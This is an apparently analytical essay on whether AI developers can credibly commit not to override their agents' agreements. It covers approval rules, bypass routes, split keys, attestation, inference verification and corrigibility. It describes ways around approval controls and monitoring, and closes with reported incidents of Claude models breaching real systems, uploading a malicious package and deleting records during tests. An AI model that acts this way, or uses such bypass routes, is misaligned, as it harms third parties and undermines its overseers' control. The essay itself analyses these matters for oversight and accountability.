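For the workshop, this suggests that an AI approver needs responsibility for the whole agreement and the authority to stop a change. An approver that checks only whether an edit is technically sound could correctly approve a line telling the agent to withdraw from bracket orders. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and they did not test what happens when a developer's management orders the agents to break a promise.

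A developer that runs its own AI approver also controls the approver's instructions and weights. If the approver refuses, management can edit it until it consents, which raises *a* from 0.1 to 1. To prevent this, someone outside the developer would have to run the approver and decide when to change it, so the workshop would still have to ask who that person was and whom they worked for.

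## Finding who can change or bypass the approval rule

Management can edit an AI approver until it consents, and can often edit the approval rule too. Suppose three outsiders must agree before anyone changes the agent, but that number is a setting in the approval software. An administrator who can set it to zero can bypass the outsiders, so anyone relying on the rule is relying on the administrator, however independent the outsiders are.

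### From the administrator to the board

At a typical developer, at least five groups could change, suspend or avoid an approval rule. The table's entries are general inferences about such companies.

| Who | How they could defeat the rule | What might restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators of the approval software | Lower the number of approvals, or add a friendly approver | A second person reviews every change to the software and its settings |
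| Holders of emergency access | Declare an emergency and skip approval | The system alerts an outsider at once, and the access expires |
| Owners of the cloud account | Give themselves permission to open the weights, or start servers that don't run the approval software | Nobody can use the owner's login alone |
| Executives who set policy | Rewrite the rule, or order an administrator to switch it off | The rule needs consent from people the executives can't dismiss |
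| Board of directors | Approve a new policy | A notice period, or a contract with the counterparty |

The executives can give orders to the first three groups, so a check on administrators alone doesn't restrain the company.

Anthropic's early plans also left management in charge of the controls, though they would restrain administrators and the people who run the servers. The non-binding plans, published in October 2024, would combine multi-party authorization with mandatory code review so that nobody kept permanent, high-privilege access to the weights. The security team would review infrastructure changes, and an Executive Risk Council, sponsored by the company's leaders, would oversee the security programme.

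Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret and apply the policy. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to that officer. An engineer could use this channel if a manager switched off the approval step to get at the weights, but not if the manager only cancelled the workshop's order, because that doesn't breach the policy.

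### Exceptions and emergency access

Companies also exempt people and programs from their rules, often for good reasons. An old program may not work with the new login system, or a contractor may need a restricted tool for a month. When Anthropic described its two-party control in May 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do. It also wanted better metrics to make sure staff resolved exceptions on time. Anthropic didn't say how many exceptions there were or which controls they affected, so the approval step may have had several or none.

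One exception that became known later affected a filter, not the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that about 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had unfiltered access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept. Apart from authorised testing, it found no worrying misuse in the 62 that the search flagged.

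The exception therefore began in the same month that Anthropic announced it was reducing exceptions, and lasted eleven months. This could have happened without anyone being dishonest. The missing record is more troubling for the workshop, because a developer with a similar exception in its approval software could change the agent without consent, and its own auditors might later find no trace.

Emergency access is an exception that a company creates on purpose. If a server fails at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep, an engineer may need to act alone. She declares an emergency, and the system gives her access, alerts her colleagues and records what she does. Her access then expires, and someone reviews the episode the next day. Engineers call this "break-glass" access, after fire alarms behind a pane of glass that anyone can break, though not without being noticed.

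The later review deters an engineer who might lose her job, but not management, which decides what counts as an emergency and probably conducts the review. Even an honest review comes too late if the workshop has already cut the metal. An emergency route is much less dangerous to the workshop if it permits only certain actions, such as stopping the agent, and if an outsider receives the alert at the same time as the engineer's colleagues.

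Exceptions can also become routine. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a goal under which the company would audit new internal models for signs of bad behaviour. The Responsible Scaling Officer could allow a temporary deployment before the audit was complete, and Anthropic added that the officer "usually will". This may be reasonable, since researchers need to use a model to study it. But a counterparty that read only the main rule would wrongly expect the audit to be finished before deployment.

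Monitoring has similar gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's monitoring does not cover all internal AI use and that there are simple ways to disable it, which it describes only in the unredacted version. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In late August, Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

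### The companies that own the machines

Other companies host Anthropic's models, so some of the people who might bypass its approval rule work for those companies. Anthropic requires these hosts to have multi-party code review, protection against their own insiders, and an approval step for deploying models. People discussing Habryka's post on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether the hosts' staff could reach the weights anyway.

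Habryka argued that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can more or less walk up to the machines. He thought anyone with physical access could probably take the weights, as long as some executives helped them avoid supervision. Even a mildly sophisticated team could read the unencrypted weights if it had unlimited access to a typical server rack while the rack was running Claude.

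A commenter in the same discussion objected that being near a server is different from having access to its data. Amazon designed its Nitro System, which underlies its cloud servers, so that no employee can reach a customer's data, even for maintenance. Because the restriction is built into the hardware, a senior manager cannot waive it. The security firm NCC Group examined the system and found no gaps that would compromise Amazon's claims.

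Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of success. He also pointed to a paper in which Anthropic had set out what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, and inferred that the data centres did not yet meet that standard. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He added that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

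The two sides were partly concerned with different attackers. Amazon's design is good evidence that a lone employee can't use the company's tools to read the weights, but weaker evidence that the weights are safe from a team that takes a server apart with an executive's help. Amazon may also be more secure than the average host. The reply used it as an example of any competent host, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions Anthropic's concern that new computing capacity is coming from providers whose security varies.

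This dispute matters less to the workshop than to someone worried about theft, because an employee who copies the weights has not changed the agent. A host could stop the agent by switching off its servers, but would have little reason to interfere with an order for brackets. The developer does have a reason, and it owns the cloud account. Amazon's design protects the developer's data from Amazon, but it doesn't prevent the developer from loading a different model at any time.

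### How a written policy changes

A developer could put its approval rule in a public policy, which would at least make changes to the rule visible. But such a policy can change often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, between September 2023 and July 2026. The first revision came after 13 months, and the last four came within five months of version 3.0.

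Some of the changes came after Anthropic had trouble meeting the earlier requirements. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the delay had allowed better evaluations and that the longer interval would avoid rushed ones. This is a sensible reason, but Anthropic was able to extend a deadline that it had itself missed.

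Version 3.0, from February 2026, made a much larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead lists safeguards in two columns. One contains the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever its competitors do. The other contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

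Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer, so each one's best choice depends on what the others do (a collective action problem). It argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

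The new version also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, while stressing that the views were his own. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people.

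Critics can reply that a commitment is most useful when it has become hard to keep, and that competition makes a pause hard to sustain. A company that may drop its promise once its rivals press ahead can therefore do so in the situation most likely to test it. Greenblatt made a related complaint in 2025, when he accused Anthropic of weakening a security requirement just before the company had to meet it. Karnofsky's defence is also awkward for a counterparty, because if the earlier policy never bound Anthropic, readers who relied on it as a binding promise were mistaken from the start.

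Anthropic kept some conditional commitments. For example, it will delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its competitors have strong safety measures. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply and will have to use its own judgment.

The collective action argument is reasonable for catastrophic risk, where one company's restraint may achieve little, but it hardly applies to the workshop's order. The workshop's brackets are still useful if Anthropic's rivals break promises to their own suppliers. A developer that won't commit to pausing unless its rivals do could therefore still commit on its own to honouring its agents' agreements.

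The Roadmap's early results are mixed but fairly encouraging. By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had archived five goals, four as completed and one as retired. It finished one of the four, an automated system for finding ways around its filters, about three months early. Another of the four involved a study of what its work would look like under extreme security. Ten days before that study was due in May, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so the same people could do more urgent security work.

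The retired goal is closer to the workshop's concern. Anthropic had aimed to check a representative sample of its training data against the published constitution that describes how Claude should behave. A counterparty might have counted on this check to catch training that made an agent less honest. Anthropic ran it, found nothing its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. The company explained this publicly 18 days after the goal's target date. A counterparty can use such a disclosure to decide whether to take the next order, but not to protect an order already under way.

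Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto at this stage. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. Schelling's house buyer could hold firm because his directors would not meet for months, but a developer's board can usually meet within days.

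A developer might not need its board to change the approval step. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, but the specifics may change. If its practice departs from what it described in a risk report, it may generally disclose this in the next report, which comes out every three to six months. In May 2025, Anthropic also reserved the right to turn off the ASL-3 measures for a model that turned out not to need them. These provisions make sense for managing security, but none would stop a developer from dropping its approval rule and overriding the agent the next day.

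A developer that wanted to bind itself could also commit in its policy to announce any loosening of the rule at least 60 days ahead, and to apply the old rule to every agreement made before the announcement. The workshop, which needs perhaps four weeks to make its brackets, could then ignore later changes. But the workshop would still need a way to enforce those terms, because a board that can rewrite the rule can change the notice period too.

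### Splitting a key

Cryptography can make an approval rule harder to rewrite. The developer can divide a key among several holders, so that nobody can use it without enough of them, instead of storing the number of approvals as a setting. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a randomly chosen amount, here 3, at each step. It works modulo 11, which means that it divides each result by 11 and keeps only the remainder:

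*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (modulo 11)

- The first holder gets *f*(1) = 10.
- The second gets *f*(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- The third gets *f*(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The first two holders can now recover the key. Their values go from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back one step from the first holder's 10 gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders' values go from 2 to 5, which is also a rise of 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. The first and third holders' values change by −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 7.

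A single holder learns nothing about the key from his own share. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at the first step, but it could have started at 0 and risen by 10, or started at 4 and risen by 6. Each of the 11 possible keys fits his share equally well. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could try every possibility. To require three holders instead of two, the developer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

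Whoever splits the key among the holders knows all of it, so a developer that creates the key alone can keep a copy and use it without the holders. To prevent this, the holders should watch the key being made inside a sealed device, or use a method in which each contributes part of the key and nobody ever sees the whole.

### Opening the weights and approving a release

A developer could use split keys in two ways. It could encrypt the stored weights and split the decryption key. Or it could have its servers run a new version of the agent only if enough holders have signed that version.

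Splitting the storage key protects the weights while they sit on a disk, but the developer has to decrypt them to run the agent. Once two holders have combined their shares, whoever controls the machine may be able to copy the key and the weights, and then won't need the holders' approval again. The holders have therefore in effect approved everything the developer later does with the model.

Requiring signatures lets the holders decide on each new version of the agent. A digital signature depends on the exact contents of a file, so a signature for one version doesn't fit the next, even if only one word has changed. Each holder can sign with a separate key, and the servers count the signatures. Alternatively, the holders can produce a threshold signature, which they compute together from their shares of a key without assembling the full key. A developer that updates its agent ten times would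 need signatures ten times, whereas it might have to ask the holders of a split storage key only once.

If the holders sign only the weights, the developer can still edit the agent's instructions, so the signed package should also include the instructions, tool permissions and routing rules. The developer could also override the agent by going back to an older version, since one that the holders approved in March still has valid signatures in June. The servers should therefore reject expired signatures or refuse any version older than the one they are running.

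Both methods fail if the developer keeps a way round them:

- **An unencrypted copy of the weights exists.** A split storage key is then useless, since the developer doesn't need to decrypt anything. The developer can also retrain the copy and run it on servers that don't check signatures.
- **The servers accept unsigned models.** Software often has a setting that turns a failed check into a warning, so that engineers can test things quickly. Anyone who can change that setting can release a new version alone.
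- **The developer can issue new keys.** Each server has a list of the keys it trusts. A developer that can edit the list can replace the outsiders' keys with keys held by three of its own employees, and every later signature will pass.

The servers can partly solve the last problem by refusing any change to the list of trusted keys unless the current holders have signed it, so the holders must approve their own replacements. But this works only on servers that enforce the rule. A developer that owns its machines, or the cloud account behind them, can set up new servers with a new list and send the agent's work there. To notice this, the workshop would need attestation, which is signed technical evidence of what the machines are running.

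### Keys that nobody can restore

A company usually wants a spare key in case the holders lose theirs, but whoever has the spare can act without the holders. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights include an irrecoverable key policy to address this. Under it, nobody keeps a master copy of the keys or an administrator's ability to reset them, so a lost key can't be recovered.

If every copy of a model's weights is encrypted and nobody can recover the key, the developer has lost the model. Replacing GPT-4, for instance, would cost OpenAI something like the estimated $78 million it spent to train it.

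This risk depends heavily on the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share in a given year, and the losses are independent. If any two of three holders can recover the key, the company loses it only when at least two shares disappear. The probability of that is about 0.7%, which for a $78 million model means an expected loss of about $570,000 a year. If any three of seven holders can recover the key, at least five shares must disappear. The probability falls to about 6 in a million, and the expected loss to about $470 a year. Both risks are higher if a single fire or software fault could destroy several shares. A developer can therefore use an irrecoverable key with little risk of losing it by accident, if it has enough holders and keeps their shares in different places.

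If a developer instead loses its signing key, the agent can go on running, but servers that enforce the rule will never accept another version. This would suit the workshop until the agent developed a fault. The developer could not then make the kind of repair that OpenAI made to its sycophantic model.

A slow recovery route is a reasonable compromise for signing keys. The developer could replace a lost key without the holders, but only after the servers had displayed a public notice for 60 days. Holders who still had their keys could cancel the replacement during that time. An order that takes four weeks would be finished before the developer could use this route to escape it.

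## Giving outsiders evidence that the agent is unchanged

The workshop can plan around a 60-day notice period only if it can see that the period exists and that the developer keeps to it. The same is true of outside approvers and split keys. The workshop bases its decision on its own estimate *p*, and a restriction it cannot observe does not change *p*. Similarly, Schelling's seller had no reason to lower his price until he saw the buyer's bet.

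Suppose that 10 of 100 developers have really bound themselves and override an agreement only 5% of the time, while the other 90 do so half the time. All 100 claim to be bound, and the workshop can't tell which ones are, so it puts *p*, the probability of an override, at 0.455 for each of them. That is above its break-even point of 0.4, so it refuses them all, including the ten that paid for outside approvers.

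Evidence is more useful the harder it is for an unbound developer to produce. Suppose all ten bound developers pass an inspection, along with 18 unbound ones. The average chance of an override among these 28 is 0.34, so the workshop accepts an order from any of them. If 45 unbound developers could pass, the average would be 0.42 and the workshop would refuse again.

### What a developer can safely reveal

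Anthropic has legitimate reasons for secrecy. Besides the details of its approval step, it removed an entire appendix from its February 2026 risk report for public safety reasons. It also redacts its Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. Anthropic says it gives the full roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but none of them represents a counterparty.

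The workshop needs to know which actions require consent, who must give it, and how the developer can change the rule. It doesn't need most of what a thief would want, such as how much activity sets off an alarm. Naming the approvers helps anyone who hopes to bribe or trick them, but IANA publishes the names of the officers who guard the internet's root key because the key's security doesn't depend on keeping those names secret.

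A developer can also prove that a secret text hasn't changed without revealing it. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Changing one word of the agent's instructions gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly write a different text with the same fingerprint. The developer should add random characters to the text before hashing it, so that outsiders can't test guesses about what it contains. The workshop could then see that the instructions had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

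### Statements, certificates and audits

The weakest evidence is a statement by the company, which is all that Anthropic has published about its approval step. A statement is easy to make, but a specific one has some value because employees who know it is false can report it, and a customer may be able to sue.

A SOC 2 report adds an independent auditor, who examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American accountants' institute. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. In February, Anthropic said it had "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards. The workshop can't tell from that wording whether an auditor tested the approval step. The company also defines the system that the auditor examines, so a good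 report helps the workshop only if that system includes the approval step.

Apple publishes a report of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that answer AI requests too demanding for a phone. The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple checks and approves each new server, a process that requires several people. EY concluded that the controls were effective from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026. It gave no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not test the physical security at three companies that house some of the servers. EY also warns that the controls may deteriorate after that period, and that readers outside a short list "may not rely on the Report".

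Timing is also a problem for the workshop. EY signed its report on June 25, eight weeks after the audit period ended, but the workshop needs only four weeks to make its brackets, so a report on the same schedule would arrive after they were finished. An audit showing that a developer kept its rule last year gives some reason to expect that it will keep it next month, but the developer may act differently if an override is unusually tempting.

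An audit of approval logs would be more directly relevant. The auditor should start from a list of changes to the agent and look for the matching approvals, because an override that skipped approval won't appear in the logs. The list must be complete, which is hard to ensure. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and an auditor could use records like these.

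Sampling is likely to miss a rare override. If a developer makes 2,000 changes a year and 100 of them lack approval, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one change lacks approval, the chance of finding it is 3%. The auditor should therefore check every cancelled agreement and sample the rest.

Technical reviewers look for flaws in the design instead. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which is similar in purpose to Apple's system. It spent 21 person-days on the architecture, 20 on encryption and attestation, and 44 on other components, including a public log. Such a review can find a way around the controls before anyone uses it, but Google can change the system afterward.

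### Public logs and attestation

An append-only log is a public list that the developer can add to but can't quietly edit. In a simple version, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, and anyone who has saved the latest fingerprint will notice. The developer could still show one log to the workshop and another to everyone else, so readers need to compare the logs they have seen.

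A log of releases proves what the developer announced and in what order. The servers may be running something else, and xAI's published history of Grok's prompts lacked a line that the Grok account later blamed for its behaviour. Attestation connects the log to the machines:

1. As a server starts, its security chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs.
2. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the hardware.
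3. An outsider checks the signature and looks for the same fingerprints in the public log.

The outsider no longer has to take the developer's word for what is running, but now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machines. Somebody must also have inspected the software behind the fingerprints, because attestation can confirm that a server runs the published software, but not that the software is sound. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned its discoverer $150,000.

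Attestation can also block a change. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes one way to do this with confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The model's weights stay encrypted outside that area. Changing the software that runs the model, or any setting the policy covers, changes the fingerprints. The server then can't get the production keys until someone approves the new fingerprints.

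According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the key-release authority sets the expected fingerprints and the policy for releasing keys. If the developer is its own authority, it can approve an override as easily as a repair. If a group of outsiders is the authority, it has a veto that the hardware enforces, as long as the developer has no unencrypted copy of the weights to run elsewhere.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Period | Whom the workshop must trust |
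|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the developer says its rule is | Until the developer changes it | The developer |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Chosen controls worked | A past period | The auditor, and the developer's choice of what to examine |
| Audit of approval logs | The changes checked had the required approvals | A past period | The auditor, and whoever compiled the list of changes |
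| Public append-only log | What the developer released, and when | From the first entry to the latest | The developer to run what it logs, and readers to compare copies |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a server has loaded | From startup, if nobody can load more software later | The chip maker, the people guarding the machines, and those who inspected the software |

### Apple's published software

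Private Cloud Compute combines the last two kinds of evidence in a consumer product. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose fingerprints match a release in the public log can read it. Apple could start a server with unlisted software, but no device would send it anything. The device checks the log automatically, so the user doesn't have to.

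Apple also removed the tools administrators normally use to log in to a running server, including those meant for emergencies. Staff can't load new code while the server is running. Requests reach the servers without the user's name or internet address, which makes it hard to treat one person differently. A developer with a similar system would find it difficult to secretly give one workshop a different version of its agent.

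But Apple decides what goes into the log, so it can release new software whenever it likes, and devices will accept it once it is logged. The design reveals changes without giving anyone outside Apple a veto. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, if that is sooner. Researchers may learn that something changed long before they can find out what, and the workshop could have delivered its brackets by then.

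ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a version of Apple's security guide that lists properties Apple can change while a server is running and files it distributes from the cloud. The guide also has chapters on agents that use tools. If a developer built a purchasing agent this way, the workshop would need to know whether a prompt or a tool permission counted as logged software or an adjustable setting.

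The number of companies that outsiders have to trust can also grow. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Apple's new version of Siri runs on a custom model from Google and on NVIDIA chips. Apple's head of software nevertheless repeated that outside researchers can continuously check Private Cloud Compute, according to the German report *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*.

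Other companies are building similar systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions Google's system and one that Meta runs for WhatsApp, and estimates a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch their own by mid-2027.

These systems protect the person who sends a request, but the workshop doesn't send one. In a paper on confidential computing, Anthropic distinguishes the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the company that supplies the servers. In the bracket example, the developer both owns and uses the model, and the workshop has none of the three roles. The developer would have to attach evidence to the order, such as a signature from an attested server together with the fingerprints of everything that produced the order.

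### Anthropic's inference verification

Anthropic has started to build something that could supply part of this evidence. In April 2026 it set a goal of developing, by September 30, a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that anyone checking them could trace them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that very sophisticated attackers might one day break in and modify a model after training, either to sabotage Anthropic's work or to make the model serve their own goals, and that reliable checks on where outputs came from would make such tampering much harder to hide.

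A check that detects an intruder swapping the weights would also detect a manager doing so, unless the manager can tell the system to expect the new weights.

On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype, which runs on production inference (the computing that produces answers for actual use) and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company had also begun signing all its internal traffic in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Signing had already revealed one integrity glitch, which Anthropic called extremely rare and benign.

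Signing text and checking weights address different problems. If one machine signs each piece of text before sending it on, the next machine can tell whether anything altered the text on the way. The signature doesn't show which model wrote the text, since a machine running the wrong weights can sign its output just as well. Signing caught the glitch, which is encouraging evidence that it works on real traffic, but Anthropic gives no details of the glitch and doesn't report that the weight check has caught anything.

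Anthropic renamed its "provable inference" project "inference verification", explaining that there are several ways to be confident in the integrity of the token stream and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The change makes sense for a security team, which can combine several imperfect checks, but a counterparty would have preferred a proof it could check for itself.

The workshop mainly lacks access to the results. Anthropic runs the models, the signing and the check, and it has announced no way for outsiders to see what the check finds. It also hasn't said how much traffic the prototype covers or who can change the list of expected weights. An independent evaluator working inside the company might be able to fill this gap. Anthropic has committed to embedding such evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a policy proposal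 on the subject by December 15, 2026. It hasn't said that they will examine inference verification.

### How to check an output against the weights

Anthropic has not described its method, but two papers from November 2025 that share an Anthropic co-author show how such a check can work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes running the check on a separate server, so that someone who controls the main servers doesn't also control the check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) measures how well such a check detects errors and tampering.

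A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds noise generated from a starting number, called a seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed always produces the same noise, so a verifier that has the same weights, input and seed can work out which token the software should have picked.

Suppose the agent is choosing between "confirm" and "cancel". The model scores them 2.0 and 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.3, for totals of 2.1 and 1.8. The verifier therefore expects "confirm". If the agent wrote "cancel", the discrepancy is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3. In general, the discrepancy is the highest total minus the total for the token that appeared, so it is zero when the agent wrote the token the verifier expected.

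Different machines round numbers slightly differently, which can reverse a near tie between two possible tokens, so even an honest server will show a few small discrepancies. The verifier averages the discrepancy over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest servers produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three openly available models. When the server was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost always detected compression of the weights to 4 bits each within 300 tokens of output, but subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. A second version compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It needed as few as two tokens to detect the same compression, but it requires the server to record and send those fingerprints.

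The tests did not include a model retrained to cancel one kind of order, such as orders for brackets. That model might match the original's output exactly until someone mentioned brackets. Random checks of its other work would then find no difference, so the verifier would have to check the disputed message.

The verifier also needs the weights, so the workshop can't use either version on a closed model. It has four alternatives, none of them satisfactory yet:

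- **An outsider checks on its behalf.** The outsider could work on a server inside the developer's security perimeter, which avoids creating another copy of the weights for thieves to target. The workshop would have to trust the outsider.
- **The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof.** This is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, and it doesn't reveal the weights. In one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, each token took 803 seconds to prove on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 100-token order would take about 22 hours.
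- **The workshop plants test tokens.** *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes how a user can hide them at random positions in a prompt and compare the results with answers calculated in advance. Someone with the weights has to calculate those answers.
- **The workshop compares the agent with its past self.** Some statistical tests need only two collections of outputs, so it could question the agent before accepting the order and again later. A harmless update might look suspicious, though, and a secret rule about brackets might not show up.

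Much of the recent research is about services that sell access to other companies' models. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a way to detect a substituted model, cites a 2026 study of deceptive claims by unofficial services. Customers of such services can compare the answers they get with those of the genuine model, but when the developer itself switches the model, the workshop has no independent original to compare against.

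### Prompts, filters and tools

Even a perfect check on the weights would miss most of the ways to override an agent. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case in which Anthropic planned to use such methods. In the document that accompanied Claude Fable in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it would quietly make the model's answers worse if a filter detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. It could do this by editing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations, or attaching a small set of extra weights. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to another model.

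A verifier with the original weights should detect the second and third methods if they change the output, because its own calculation wouldn't include them. It would miss the first if it were given the edited prompt, because the model would have responded correctly to that prompt, including an instruction that the workshop knew nothing about.

Forethought points out that a developer could apply such changes to one group or person and quickly undo them, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. It recommends that developers pledge not to use hidden interventions and publish standards for the whole system as well as the model. An employee who discovered a breach could then report a specific violation. Forethought considers such pledges fairly weak protection and expects outside verification to follow.

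For the workshop, the signed record of an order should therefore include fingerprints of the instructions, filter settings, tool permissions and model-selection rule, as well as the weights. An attested server could produce such a record. The record still wouldn't show a cancellation that a purchasing manager sent by email, but the workshop would learn of that from the email itself.

### When detecting an override is enough

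This evidence is meant to reveal an override, which only a control such as the key-release authority can stop. Detection may be enough if the developer has to pay for each override that is detected. Suppose it owes the workshop 10, enough to make up for a cancelled order. If the chance of detection is *d*, the developer expects to pay 10 × *d*, so it has no financial reason to cancel unless cancelling saves it more than that. At *d* = 0.5, the payment deters any cancellation that saves less than 5.

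The workshop can benefit even if it deters nothing. If the developer still cancels half the time, the order is worth

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6 + 10*d*) = −1 + 5*d*

This is above zero once *d* exceeds 0.2. A developer could raise *d* almost to 1 by promising the payment whenever the order fails for any reason on its side. The workshop can see that nobody has paid for the brackets, so it could make its claim without attestation.

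Evidence about the agent matters more when the counterparty can't observe the result. Suppose the workshop tells the agent the lowest price it will accept, and the agent promises not to pass this on to the developer's other buyers. If someone changes the agent's instructions and the price leaks, the workshop may notice only that it is getting worse offers.

Rinberg and colleagues observe that any detection scheme forces an attacker to either risk discovery or stay below its detection threshold. This limits a thief, who has to move an enormous file, much more than it limits someone overriding the agent, who can cancel an order or reveal a price with one short message.

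Detection also fails as a deterrent if the developer can't pay, if the gain from one breach exceeds any penalty, or if money can't repair the harm. In those cases the counterparty needs a control that prevents the override.

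## Keeping an emergency stop while restricting other overrides

The most serious objection to binding a developer is that a control that prevents overrides can also prevent repairs. Any agent may turn out to be faulty, and a faulty agent that nobody can correct is dangerous to everyone it deals with, including the counterparty.

### Why a developer must be able to correct its agent

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, argues that people should be able to correct them. Training is imprecise, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody has noticed. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine the people who are entitled to adjust it, retrain it or shut it down.

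Its argument has four cases. If a model accepts correction, the world loses very little when the model's values are good, and people can avert disaster when they are bad. If a model resists correction, one with good values may do no harm, but only because its developer was lucky, and one with bad values could be catastrophic. Since nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model's values are good, it is safer to build models that accept correction.

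Several incidents in 2026 show why developers need to be able to correct their models. On August 31, Anthropic discussed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity filters, and a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, that it had not found until August. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

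Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it would have accepted the model's persuasive reasoning that the systems were simulated. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A purchasing agent's failures will probably be more mundane, but its developer may be no better at predicting them.

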